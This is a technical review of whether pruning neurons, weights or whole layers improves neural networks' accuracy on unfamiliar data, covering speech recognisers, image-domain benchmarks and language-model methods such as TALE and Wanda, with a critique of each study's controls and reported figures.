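The random deletions should take the same number from each layer as the scored ones, because some layers are much more fragile than others. All four comparisons need to measure out-of-domain error directly, because a dense network with extra training might match the pruned one on ordinary photographs and still do worse in fog, or the other way round. The first explanation in the table could still account for the gains on corrupted images from rewinding.

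### Deletion with no retraining

Noise injection and better training both depend on training after the deletion, so neither can explain a gain that appears as soon as the neurons are removed. In Bartoldson and colleagues' explanation, the deletion itself lowers accuracy, and the benefit comes during recovery, as the surviving filters learn under the disturbance. The improvement that Jin and colleagues found on correctly labelled data comes from extra training, and the improvement on mislabelled data comes from retraining with too few weights to memorise the errors. Mitra and Franco's description suggests that they did no retraining, in which case neither explanation applies to their recogniser.

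Bartoldson and colleagues measure instability as the proportion of accuracy lost immediately after pruning. If accuracy is taken as 100% minus the word error rate, deleting 41 neurons by the mutual-information score lowered in-domain accuracy from 90.9% to 90.8%, an instability of 0.1%. In the real room, the same deletion raised accuracy from 57.6% to 61.1%, an instability of minus 6%. Accuracy on unfamiliar speech improved immediately, so there was no loss to recover from.

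Random deletion would show whether those 41 neurons were harmful in reverberant rooms or whether almost any small disturbance to the layer would have helped. Without retraining, each random set needs only one more pass over the test recordings. With 19 random sets of 41 neurons, the scored set would have a one-in-20 chance of beating them all if it were no better than random. Another quick check is to replace each deleted neuron's output with its average on the training speech instead of zero. If the gain disappeared, it came from shifting the next layer's inputs, not from removing what the neurons responded to.

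In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) made similar comparisons on language models specialised for mathematics or programming. They scored neurons by how much more active they were on the model's own task than on dialogue and reading comprehension, then deleted the lowest-scoring 5% to 35% of each feed-forward layer. Before any retraining, this harmed every model less than deleting random neurons did, at every pruning level, although they drew only two random sets. Deleting about 10% of neurons, starting with the highest-scoring, destroyed performance completely, whereas Mitra and Franco's recogniser still worked after losing a similar share of one layer.

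The score identified neurons whose deletion did less harm, but every deletion lowered accuracy on the task. At 5% deletion, the larger mathematics model fell from 94.5% to 93.3% and the smaller programming model from 62.8% to 47.6%. Siam and colleagues tested the models on the tasks they were built for, so the results don't show whether deleting the same neurons would help or hurt on unfamiliar problems.

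## Scores that compare domains before deleting

Siam and colleagues compared each neuron's activity on two kinds of text to keep the neurons that specialise in one of them. Someone who wants a network to cope with unfamiliar data might do the reverse and delete the neurons whose behaviour changes between domains. This approach would remove a neuron for being unreliable, even if it contributes a great deal on the training data.

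Suppose a network learns to recognise dogs from photographs and cartoons, and one of its channels responds to thick black outlines. The channel helps with cartoons, so a saliency score could rank it high. But it is far more active on cartoons than on photographs, so a score that compares domains would put it among the first to delete. This assumes that a channel so sensitive to drawing style will cause errors in a third style. If that style is pencil sketches, however, the outline channel may be the most useful one the network has.

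Comparing domains requires data from at least two of them. Domain adaptation methods use unlabelled images from the setting where the network will work, while domain generalisation methods use several training domains and no data from the new one. A common test for domain generalisation is PACS, which has about 10,000 pictures of seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth, then average the results over the four choices of test style. OfficeHome works the same way, with 65 kinds of object in four styles.

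### Why ordinary pruning might widen the mismatch

Guo, Qi and Shi (2023), in *DomainDrop*, put the case for removing unstable channels as an upper limit on the error $R_{\text{new}}$ in an unseen domain:

$$R_{\text{new}} \le \sum_i \pi_i R_i + d(\bar D, D_{\text{new}}) + \max_{i,j} d(D_i, D_j) + C$$

Here $R_i$ is the error on training domain $D_i$, $\bar D$ is the mixture of training domains closest to the new one, and $\pi_i$ is the share of $D_i$ in that mixture. The discrepancy $d$ measures how much a channel's outputs differ between two domains, averaged over all channels. $C$ stands for the remaining terms.

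Because $d$ is an average, deleting a channel can raise or lower it. If four channels have discrepancies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, $d$ is 0.30. Deleting the last channel lowers $d$ to 0.13, while deleting the first raises it to 0.37. Pruning by a saliency score that ignores domains could easily remove the first. According to Sazdar and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued on theoretical grounds that standard pruning increases the discrepancy between domains. *Accelerating Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Transfer Channel Pruning* (2019) gives a similar warning about compressing networks that have been adapted to a new domain.

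The argument is weaker than it looks for the neurons at the bottom of a saliency ranking. A channel that always outputs zero has no discrepancy between domains, so deleting it raises the average discrepancy without changing the network's answers. A higher average therefore needn't mean more errors. The limit on error can also fall while the real error rises, and nobody can calculate the distance to the new domain without data from it.

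Guo and colleagues test the idea during training. They attach a small classifier to the network's layers that predicts which domain an image came from, and score each channel by how much it contributes to the correct prediction. They then switch off a third of a layer's channels at a time, with high-scoring channels most likely to be chosen. For a ResNet-18, this raised accuracy from 81.00% to 85.06% on PACS and from 63.59% to 65.30% on OfficeHome, averaged over five runs. Most of the PACS gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 71.67% to 83.15%, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed.

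All the channels are restored when the network is tested, so this is a targeted kind of dropout, and Bartoldson and colleagues' noise explanation could account for the gain. The domain comparison may not be necessary. Guo and colleagues list a score of 85.15% on PACS for a rival method that mutes the features most useful for recognising the object, although that method did slightly worse than ordinary training on OfficeHome.

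### The domain similarity score

Sun (2023), in *Pruning for Better Domain Generalizability*, deletes channels permanently. A channel's activation map $T_i(x)$ is the grid of outputs that its filter produces across image $x$. Sun writes each map out as a list of numbers, scales it to a standard length (an operation written $\gamma$), averages the lists within each domain, and multiplies the two averages together position by position:

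$$S_i = \bigl\langle\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_1}[\gamma(T_i(x))],\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_2}[\gamma(T_i(x))] \,\bigr\rangle$$

The channels with the lowest scores in each layer go, and the rest of the network gets some retraining.

Maps with only two positions, left and right, show what the score measures. A channel that always fires on the left in both domains has an average map of (1, 0) in each and scores 1. If it fires on the left in one domain and on the right in the other, it scores 0. If it fires on the left in both but ten times as strongly in the second, it still scores 1, because the scaling removes differences in strength. A neuron that fires far more strongly in an echoing room could therefore pass this test, provided its pattern of activity kept the same shape.

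The score also penalises variation within a domain. Suppose a channel activates on the left for half the images in each domain and on the right for the other half. Its average is (0.5, 0.5) in both domains, so it scores 0.5 even though it behaves identically in the two. A channel that activates in the same spot for every image scores 1, even though it carries no information about what is in the picture.

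Dillard, Shinya and Suzuki (2019), in *Domain Adaptation Regularization for Spectral Pruning*, had already warned that choosing neurons only for agreement between domains would favour neurons with constant outputs. Their method mainly keeps the neurons that best reconstruct the rest of the layer. It uses agreement between domains, in the neurons' averages and in how they vary together, as a correction to choose between neurons of similar value.

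The correction was tested on a network trained with labelled photographs of house numbers and unlabelled handwritten digits, using images from both domains to choose which neurons to delete. At 98% compression, without retraining, it raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 84.4% to 89.3%. At 96% compression it made little difference (95.2% against 94.6%). The uncompressed network got 96.6%, so comparing domains reduced the accuracy lost to pruning but did not improve on the original network.

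A side experiment by Dillard and colleagues is relevant to the concern that neurons inactive in one domain matter in another. They selected first-layer neurons to keep, once using house numbers, the old domain, and once using handwritten digits, the new one. Neurons selected only with house numbers had an average activation rate of 0.79 on house numbers and 0.65 on handwriting. Those selected only with handwriting had rates of 0.77 and 0.84. Ranking neurons on house numbers would therefore have removed some that are more active on handwriting, and the pruned network did best when the main score used handwritten digits alone.

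### Plain digits and coloured ones

Sun's clearest test uses a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of plain handwritten digits, and tested on MNIST-M, which blends the digits with patches of colour photographs. The table gives accuracy on MNIST-M after deleting 40% of the channels.

| Channels deleted | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.30% | – |
| Least similar across domains | 61.14% | 63.21% |
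| Most similar across domains | 55.93% | 58.35% |

Deletion alone raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The speech experiment also showed a gain before any retraining. Reversing the score is a good control because both pruned networks lost the same number of channels. Their accuracies differed by about five points both before and after retraining, so the choice of channels clearly mattered.

Retraining added 2.1 to 2.4 points regardless of which channels were removed. The dense network might have gained a similar amount from the same retraining, which would account for about half of its final 3.9-point deficit. Sun reports no results for retraining the dense network or for deleting channels at random.

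With 60% of the channels removed, the gain over the dense network exceeded five points. Deleting the filters with the smallest weights and retraining gave only a small improvement. The comparison is uneven because Sun's score used information that weight magnitude lacks. The score compared the plain digits with the coloured ones and averaged over the whole dataset, so images from the test domain apparently influenced which channels were deleted. An engineer with such images could also adapt the network to them. In Mitra and Franco's recogniser, adaptation reduced errors several times as much as deletion did. Sun reports no repeated runs or spread for any of the digit results.

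On PACS and OfficeHome, the score compares only the three training domains, so these tests avoid the problem with test-domain images. Sun started from networks trained with MIRO, a method that keeps a network's features close to those it had before training on the task, and removed 10% of the channels. Accuracy rose from 85.4% to 86.5% on PACS and from 70.5% to 71.4% on OfficeHome. Each figure averages four runs, with only one run for each held-out style.

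Sun's gains of about one point exceed the 0.4-point spread in MIRO's published averages on both benchmarks. However, Sun's figures for the dense networks match those averages to the decimal, so they may describe somebody else's training runs and not the networks that Sun pruned. When Sazdar and colleagues trained networks with MIRO themselves, the dense networks reached 87.8% and 71.7%, higher than Sun's pruned ones. Two rounds of training can evidently differ by more than the gain in question. Sun published the dense networks along with the code, so anyone could settle this by testing them on the held-out styles.

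### Ordinary scores on the same benchmarks

A domain score would be less necessary if ordinary pruning already helped on these benchmarks, but it mostly hurts. Cai, Li and Kot (2022), in *Toward domain generalized pruning by scoring out-of-distribution importance*, removed filters from networks trained on PACS and retrained them. They used the slope-based score that Molchanov and colleagues proposed in 2019, and then a version of their own. These are the accuracies for ResNet-50, averaged over the four held-out styles, with five runs for each:

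| Filters removed | Score | Training styles | Held-out style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1% | 86.1% |
| 50% | Slope-based | 99.4% | 84.0% |
| 50% | Cai and colleagues' | 98.9% | 84.5% |
| 70% | Slope-based | 96.8% | 78.3% |
| 70% | Cai and colleagues' | 97.7% | 80.7% |

After half the filters had gone, accuracy rose on the styles the network had trained on and fell on the one it hadn't.

Cai and colleagues' score adds a term for how a filter affects the spread of errors across training domains. If $R_i$ is the error on domain $i$, $\bar R$ the average error and $\theta$ the filter's weights, a filter's importance is

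$$I = \left(\frac{\partial \bar R}{\partial \theta}\,\theta\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial \operatorname{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\partial \theta}\,\theta\right)^2$$

A filter is thus kept if removing it would make the network's errors much less even. Because of the square, it is also kept if removing it would make them much more even, although that deletion would presumably be desirable. The score still beat the plain slope-based one in 13 of 16 comparisons. It reduced the loss on unseen styles, but the average stayed below the dense network's. Sazdar and colleagues list the 50% result as a gain of 0.2 points because they compare it with their own weaker dense network. It is a loss of 1.6 points compared with the network that Cai and colleagues pruned.

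Retraining may have caused part of the drop. Cai and colleagues also pruned networks trained with CORAL, which pushes a network to produce similar features in every training domain. These networks' accuracy on unseen styles fell further, from 87.3% to 81.2%. Cai and colleagues retrained them with the ordinary objective, without CORAL's extra term, and suspect that this mismatch undid some of the earlier training.

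Sazdar and colleagues tested ordinary scores without any retraining. They deleted single weights from trained ResNet-50 networks and measured accuracy on the held-out styles:

| Weights deleted | PACS, magnitude | PACS, slope-based | OfficeHome, magnitude | OfficeHome, slope-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 84.4% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 20% | 84.2% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 84.3% | 72.7% | 67.0% | 58.2% |
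| 60% | 82.3% | 32.5% | 63.2% | 17.8% |
| 80% | 46.9% | 16.5% | 17.8% | 2.4% |

This experiment is close in design to Mitra and Franco's, but uses pictures instead of speech, and the table shows no gain from pruning. Magnitude was a very good guide to which weights the network could spare, whereas deleting 20% of the weights at random reduced accuracy to 20.0% on PACS and 2.2% on OfficeHome, not far from guessing. But the weights chosen by magnitude weren't harming accuracy in the new style either. The smallest deletion was a fifth of the weights across the network, so the table doesn't show what would happen after removing a few dozen neurons from one layer.

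### Gradients that agree in sign

Sazdar and colleagues' own method, Domain-Aware Pruning, looks at how each training domain would like to change a weight. The gradient $g_k$ is the slope of the error on domain $k$ with respect to that weight, and its sign tells whether the weight should go up or down to reduce the error. For $K$ training domains, the sensitivity of weight $w$ is

$$S[w] = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{m<n}\operatorname{sign}(g_m)\,\operatorname{sign}(g_n)$$

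The sum adds +1 for each pair of domains whose gradients have the same sign and −1 for each pair whose signs differ. With three domains there are three pairs. If the gradients are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, all three pairs agree and the sensitivity is −1. If they are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, one pair agrees and two differ, so the sensitivity is $-(1-1-1)/3 = +1/3$. These are the only two possible values with three domains, unless a gradient is exactly zero. Gradients of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.0001 also give +1/3, because the formula uses only the signs.

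The method combines the sensitivity with a learned number $\lambda$ for each weight, which gives a probability $\sigma(\lambda) = 1/(1+e^{-\lambda})$ of keeping that weight. The trained weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the $\lambda$ values to keep the training error low and reach a chosen sparsity. The method then replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda - \alpha S$, where $S$ is a running average of the sensitivity, and deletes every weight whose keep-probability is below one half. On PACS, $\alpha$ was 2, so a keep-probability of 50% would rise to 88% if the weight's gradients always agreed and fall to 34% if one domain's gradient always disagreed with the others.

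*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) had used the same sign test to decide which weights to update. Its method skips the update to a weight when different training domains would move that weight in opposite directions, and it doesn't delete any weights.

Agreement between domains is hard to interpret in a network that has finished training, because training adjusts the weights to minimize the average error over those domains. At an exact minimum, a weight's gradients from the different domains add up to zero, so they can't all be positive or all be negative. Any agreement must come from incomplete training, from chance in the small batches of images used to compute the gradients, or from the deletions, which move the network away from its minimum. If the deletions are the main source, the sensitivity should become more informative as pruning removes more weights.

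### Where the gains stop

Sazdar and colleagues tested their method on five benchmarks, running each setting three times. Besides PACS and OfficeHome, they used VLCS (photographs from four collections), TerraIncognita (wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at different sites) and DomainNet (345 kinds of object in six styles). The table gives percentage accuracy on the held-out domains.

| Weights deleted | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
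|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 77.4 | 67.7 | 54.2 | 43.6 | 65.7 |
| 20% | 85.8 | 77.2 | 69.0 | 53.2 | 44.5 | 65.9 |
| 40% | 87.8 | 76.8 | 69.9 | 51.1 | 43.9 | 65.9 |
| 60% | 87.2 | 75.1 | 65.9 | 48.2 | 42.6 | 63.8 |
| 80% | 86.0 | 72.8 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 43.5 | 62.2 |

Sazdar and colleagues say pruning works best at 40% to 60% sparsity, but their averages peak at 20% to 40%, and at 60% the pruned network beats the dense one only on PACS. The gains of about two points on PACS and OfficeHome at 40% are much larger than the spread between runs. On VLCS and TerraIncognita, every level of pruning lowered accuracy. They suggest that the camera sites in TerraIncognita differ so much that the network has little spare capacity. All the sparsity levels were measured during one run that continued to 99.9%, so a run that aimed for 40% might do better.

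Domain-Aware Pruning also beats magnitude pruning. At 80% sparsity on PACS, its accuracy is 86.0%, compared with 46.9% for magnitude pruning. But magnitude pruning deletes weights in a single step, while Domain-Aware Pruning has up to 100,000 steps to learn from labelled images which weights to keep. This is a form of training, as it was with edge-popup, even though the weights themselves don't change.

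Setting $\alpha$ to zero is a fairer test of the domain comparison because it removes the sensitivity and nothing else. In the four test domains for which Sazdar and colleagues plot the result, the two versions performed almost the same at low sparsity and differed only as pruning became heavier. The sensitivity therefore seems to help mostly by slowing the decline in performance. At least some of the improvement over the dense network at light sparsity probably comes from learning which weights to keep, whether or not domains are compared.

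The method improved networks trained with CORAL even more, raising accuracy on OfficeHome from 65.4% to 68.7% with 60% of the weights deleted. But the published figure for a dense network trained with CORAL is 68.6%, so pruning may mostly have made up for a poor starting point. Networks trained with MIRO started at 71.7% on OfficeHome and gained at most 0.4 points before falling to 70.0% with 60% of the weights deleted. On PACS they gained up to 1.3 points.

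An engineer with no data from the new domain also has to decide when to stop deleting weights. Accuracy on the training domains is a poor guide, because it stays high long after accuracy on the held-out domain has begun to fall. When Sazdar and colleagues chose the sparsity by validation on the training domains, they deleted between 63% and 79% of the weights, depending on the benchmark. The resulting networks beat the dense ones by 1.3 points on PACS and 0.3 on DomainNet but lost 3.5 to 7.1 points on the other three benchmarks. They averaged 63.2% over all five, against 65.7% for the dense networks.

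## Language models: removing influential neurons and whole layers

Labelled examples of the new task make it much easier to decide what to delete and when to stop. Two recent methods for language models test deletions on such examples and keep those that raise accuracy. One removes the most influential neurons of a single layer, and the other removes entire layers. Neither requires retraining, and their reported gains over the dense network are often larger than Mitra and Franco's.

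A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Most language models are stacks of a few dozen layers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which consists of neurons much like those in Mitra and Franco's recogniser.

### Deleting the most influential neurons

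Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that models learn shortcuts, such as linking a keyword to a particular answer. A shortcut that worked on the training data can make a model confidently wrong on a new task. If so, the neurons responsible should be among those that influence its answers most, so the method deletes the most influential neurons.

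Let $M$ be the highest logit the model gives for a question, which belongs to its preferred answer, right or wrong. For a neuron with weights $w_j$, the score is

$$\text{score}_j = w_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(\alpha w_j)}{\partial w_j}\,d\alpha$$

The calculation scales the neuron's weights up from zero to their full size and averages the slope of $M$ along the way. If nothing else changes, the result is $M$ with the neuron minus $M$ without it. A neuron that raises the top logit from 11.2 to 12.0 scores 0.8. The score resembles the oracle described earlier, but it measures confidence instead of error, so it needs no labels. Scoring all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, takes less than five seconds per question. Scaling each neuron separately would take longer than that, so the program presumably scales many at once and divides the joint effect among them.

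Ali and colleagues average the scores over ten questions from the new task. They then try deleting the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 40% of the neurons in one layer at a time (up to 50% in their pseudocode), and keep the combination of layer and percentage that gives the highest accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, there are 256 combinations, each removing between about 700 and 5,700 neurons.

The table shows accuracy before and after deletion, in per cent, for three models of similar size. The tasks are judging whether one sentence follows from another (NLI), answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), rating a sentence's sentiment on a two-point or five-point scale (SST2 and SST5), answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event (COPA).

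| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 59.3 → 61.0 | 66.7 → 69.6 | 65.7 → 70.5 |
| MMLU | 63.5 → 66.8 | 60.7 → 62.7 | 70.2 → 74.6 |
| SST2 | 88.9 → 92.1 | 88.0 → 92.4 | 87.6 → 90.4 |
| SST5 | 48.8 → 50.7 | 45.7 → 48.2 | 42.5 → 52.9 |
| BoolQ | 75.2 → 82.4 | 86.1 → 87.7 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| COPA | 88.8 → 95.2 | 93.2 → 95.4 | 96.8 → 97.4 |

All 18 results improved, and the gain seems fairly stable. With Llama 3.1 8B on BoolQ, five random choices of the ten questions gave an average of 82.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points.

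Mitra and Franco also lowered error by deleting high-saliency neurons from one layer, whereas Siam and colleagues destroyed their models by deleting the top-scoring tenth of neurons. The search probably explains the difference. Ali and colleagues expect the top neurons to be essential in some layers, and the search skips those layers.

The only other deletion Ali and colleagues tried was random. It left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places in 12 of the 18 cases and never changed it by more than 0.04 points. It is hard to see how removing hundreds or thousands of neurons could leave the score on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, exactly the same, so the random deletions may have been much smaller. A fair control would put random neurons through the same search over layers and percentages, because the best of 256 random deletions might also beat the dense model. The lowest-scoring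 neurons, which they did not try deleting, need the same test. Their results are evidence that removing influential neurons can help, but not that it helps more than removing low-saliency ones.

It is also unclear how much labelled data the method needs. Ali and colleagues describe it as working without labels, but this is true only of the scoring. The search measures accuracy, which requires the right answers. They say in one place that the search uses the same ten questions as the scoring, and in another that it uses a separate validation set. One of their checks makes the first account hard to believe. They ran the method on questions that the model already answered correctly, and accuracy on BoolQ rose to 85.3%, higher than with randomly chosen questions. If the search had used only those questions, the dense model would have started at 100% and no deletion could have improved its accuracy.

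When labelled data was plentiful, training on it still improved results much more than deletion did. For the older Llama 2 7B, deletion raised BoolQ accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the full training set raised it to 88.8%. On NLI, deletion gained less than one point, compared with 27 points for fine-tuning.

### Removing whole layers

A layer sounds too large to remove without ruining a model, but language models have a structure that makes it possible. Each layer adds something to the numbers it receives and passes the sum on. If $h_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the calculation inside it, then

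$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Removing the layer sets $F_\ell$ to zero, so the next layer receives $h_{\ell-1}$, which is often similar to what it would have received anyway.

*TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposed TALE, a simple method for choosing which layers to remove. It measures the model's accuracy with each layer removed in turn, using 500 to 1,500 labelled examples of the task, and permanently drops the layer whose removal gives the highest accuracy. It repeats this until accuracy falls too far below the unpruned model's. For a 32-layer model this takes an hour or two on one processor. On a set of harder school mathematics problems, removing a single layer raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 39% to 59%.

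TALE measures the result of each deletion directly, without a saliency score. Naim and colleagues found that the usual substitutes for this measurement did badly. One is the similarity between a layer's input and its output. The reasoning is that a layer that changes its input little can't matter much, so high similarity is the layer-level equivalent of low saliency. Removing two layers chosen by similarity cut accuracy on easy science questions from 79.5% to 58.5%.

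Mutual information was also a poor guide to which layers to remove. Naim and colleagues estimated how much information each layer's output carries about the correct answer, and found several layers where it drops sharply. TALE removed some of those layers, but removing all of them led to very poor performance.

They also compared layer removal with fine-tuning. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

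| Task | Original | Layers removed | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| MMLU | 54.9 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 64.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 75.3 | 81.9 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.1 | 37.1 | 42.7 | 50.9 |

As in the speech experiment, training on the new task beat deletion every time. More surprisingly, removing layers still helped after fine-tuning (last column), by more than eight points on GSM8K, even though the test data should then be in-domain.

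### Shifted functions

*TAPIOCA* (Sharma, Naim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, conflicts with that column. Its main finding is that TALE helps only on out-of-domain data. The clearest evidence comes from a small model whose training data the researchers controlled exactly.

They trained a 12-layer network to read pairs of numbers $(x, f(x))$ from a straight line $f(x) = ax + b$ and predict $f(x)$ for a new $x$. During training, $a$ and $b$ lay between −1 and 1. The dense network's mean squared error on new lines from that range was 0.000008, and removing any layer increased this error.

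When Sharma and colleagues drew $a$ and $b$ from the wider range of −2 to 2, the dense network's error rose to 0.0405. Pruning with TALE, guided by lines from that range, reduced the error by 15%, to 0.0344. On lines from the original range, the pruned network's error was 0.0118, about 1,500 times the dense network's.

The wider range includes the original one, so its average error understates the gain from pruning on unfamiliar lines. A quarter of the lines drawn from it have both $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1, and the pruned network is worse on those. On the remaining lines, pruning reduces the average error from about 0.054 to 0.042, or by 22%. Most of the damage from the mismatch still remains, as it did in the reverberant rooms. On a mixture of both ranges, pruning would help only if at least about two thirds of the lines came from the wider one.

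TALE found no layers to remove with ranges up to ±1.5, although the dense network's error at ±1.5 was already 200 times its in-domain value. Gains began at ±1.6, reached 20% at ±3 and shrank to 7% at ±10. If this pattern held more generally, removing layers would help only when the mismatch was severe. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because Sharma and colleagues list the pruned networks' errors as validation scores, which suggests that they used the same lines to choose the layers and to measure the improvement. Their tables are also inconsistent about which layers were removed. At ±2, one lists only layer 11 and another lists layers 7 and 11, with the same relative gain.

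### Which tests count as in-domain?

Sharma and colleagues then fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 120B, on either mathematics or computer code. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after TALE, using the paper's test labels.

| Tuned on | Test | Listed as | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH500 | In-domain | 87.5 → 87.5 | 94.0 → 94.0 |
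| Mathematics | MMLU mathematics | Out-of-domain | 36.7 → 44.1 | 47.0 → 54.0 |
| Mathematics | BoolQ | Out-of-domain | 83.7 → 86.7 | 93.0 → 94.0 |
| Code | Code Alpaca | In-domain | 55.0 → 51.0 | 81.0 → 78.0 |
| Code | MMLU mathematics | Out-of-domain | 43.0 → 45.4 | 41.0 → 44.6 |
| Code | MMLU school computer science | Out-of-domain | 74.0 → 78.0 | 85.0 → 88.0 |
| Code | MMLU college computer science | Out-of-domain | 53.0 → 61.0 | 78.0 → 81.0 |

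In the table, every out-of-domain score rises and no in-domain score does, but the text describes two of the results differently. The smaller mathematics model's 7.4-point gain is on the mathematics part of MMLU in the table but on the whole of MMLU in the text. For the larger model, MMLU mathematics is the in-domain test in the text but is listed as out-of-domain in the table, with a gain of 7 points. If the text were right, that gain would contradict the claim that layer removal never helps in-domain.

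A more serious problem with MATH500 is that, according to an appendix, the smaller model's training data included all 500 problems, each repeated ten times. Its 87.5% is therefore accuracy on problems it had already seen with their solutions, which is not an in-domain test in the sense used so far. Removing a layer could easily disturb what the model had memorised, which may explain the conflict with the GSM8K result, where removal helped after fine-tuning on the same task. Whether layer removal helps on new problems of a familiar kind remains unsettled.

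The code rows have a smaller inconsistency. Sharma and colleagues mark both in-domain results as cases where no removal helped. With nothing removed, the scores should not have changed, but they fell by 4 and 3 points. The two computer-science tests have only 100 questions each, so a gain of 3 points means three more correct answers. Naim and colleagues found that the choice of layers becomes stable only with more than 500 examples.

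The nature of the mismatch is also unclear. The model whose mathematics score fell to 36.7% had trained on worked solutions that end in a written answer, whereas an MMLU answer is one of four letters. The 8-billion-weight model tuned on code did better on these mathematics questions than the one tuned on mathematics, so the format may have been more unfamiliar than the subject. If the 36.7% does refer to the whole of MMLU, the gain also looks less useful. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.9% in one of the studies above and 63.5% in the other, so the pruned model, at 44.1%, would then have recovered only part of what it lost in fine-tuning.

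### Layers that amplify a distortion

Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains to removing layers that amplify the effects of unfamiliar inputs. Training adjusts each layer to the kind of numbers it usually receives. An unfamiliar input produces slightly different numbers, and some layers enlarge the difference, so later layers receive numbers unlike any they were trained on. Removing an amplifying layer brings the numbers closer to the familiar range. The same layer is useful on familiar inputs, so removing it makes the network perform worse on them.

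The TALE paper measures how far the network's representation of the last token lies from those of the earlier tokens at each layer. In the 8-billion-weight mathematics model, these distances were similar for MATH500 and MMLU up to about layer 14, after which they were larger for MMLU. Removing the layers that TALE chose brought the MMLU distances closer to the MATH500 ones.

Removing layers does not always make distances smaller, as it might if each layer simply added something. Sharma and colleagues trained a version of the small network on $a$ and $b$ between 1 and 2, then tested it on the range from −1 to 1. This time the unfamiliar lines produced distances that were too small, and removing layers increased them. In both experiments, removing layers moved the distances towards the familiar values, as the explanation predicts.

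The evidence about individual layers is weaker. For each layer, the researchers fitted the single matrix that best maps its inputs to its outputs and measured how much the layer lengthens its input vectors. Layer 3 of the mathematics model typically lengthened them 1.2 times on mathematics questions and 8.5 times on questions about religion, almost entirely along one direction. This layer amplifies unfamiliar inputs far more than familiar ones, but TALE doesn't remove it. Layer 25, which TALE does remove, lengthened the religion questions' representations by only 9%.

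They also tried to show that the distortion causes the errors. On school mathematics questions from MMLU, the full model scored 36.0%, and removing layer 23 raised this to 37.8%. Keeping the layer but following it with a matrix that approximately reverses its effect gave 37.5%, while random matrices of similar strength reduced accuracy almost to chance. But a good enough reversal would give the same result as removing the layer, whatever the layer was doing wrong. The test therefore shows that the layer's effect can be undone, but not that the change in distances causes the errors. The gains are also small, about five questions out of 270, and layer 23 isn't in either of the two lists that Sharma and colleagues give of the layers removed for MMLU.

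A simpler test supports the more modest claim that the gain doesn't depend on the network being shorter. The test multiplied the contribution of one removed layer by a factor $\alpha$, lowered from 1 to 0 in steps. MMLU accuracy went from 36.7% through 37.4%, 37.0%, 37.8% and 37.8% to 38.9%, so weakening the layer helped slightly even before it was fully removed. Similarly, Bartoldson and colleagues' gains didn't depend on the network being smaller.

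Amplification could also happen in a speech recogniser, which would fit Mitra and Franco's 2017 idea that distortions spread from layer to layer. But TALE's results can't confirm this, because it removes whole layers, including thousands of neurons and all the attention calculations. Neither method tests the deletion of low-saliency neurons, since Ali and colleagues remove the most influential ones. Both methods also use labelled examples to adapt a model to a known task, while Mitra and Franco's scores didn't need labelled examples.

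### Low-saliency weights and the text used to score them

Wanda and SparseGPT, two standard pruning methods for language models, are closer to the original question. Both delete parts with low saliency, need no labels and leave out retraining, although they remove single weights instead of neurons. Wanda multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input, measured over a sample of text:

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\,\lVert x_j \rVert$$

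Squaring this gives the Optimal Brain Damage score for the error in that layer's own output. SparseGPT applies Optimal Brain Surgeon one layer at a time, including the compensating update.

The models were trained on nearly every kind of text, so the relevant mismatch is between the scoring sample and the text on which people later use the model. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, compared 15 kinds of scoring text. Each sample had 128 passages of 2,048 tokens. The table shows the percentage of its original performance that Llama 3.1 8B kept after losing 60% of its weights. C4 is a collection of web pages, MetaMath is a set of mathematics problems, and the mixture draws equally on general, commonsense, code and mathematics texts.

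| Method | Scoring text | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | None | 14.5 | 20.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Wanda | C4 | 41.7 | 80.6 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| Wanda | MetaMath | 35.3 | 80.0 | 6.7 | 17.9 |
| Wanda | Mixture | 40.9 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| SparseGPT | C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| SparseGPT | MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| SparseGPT | Mixture | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

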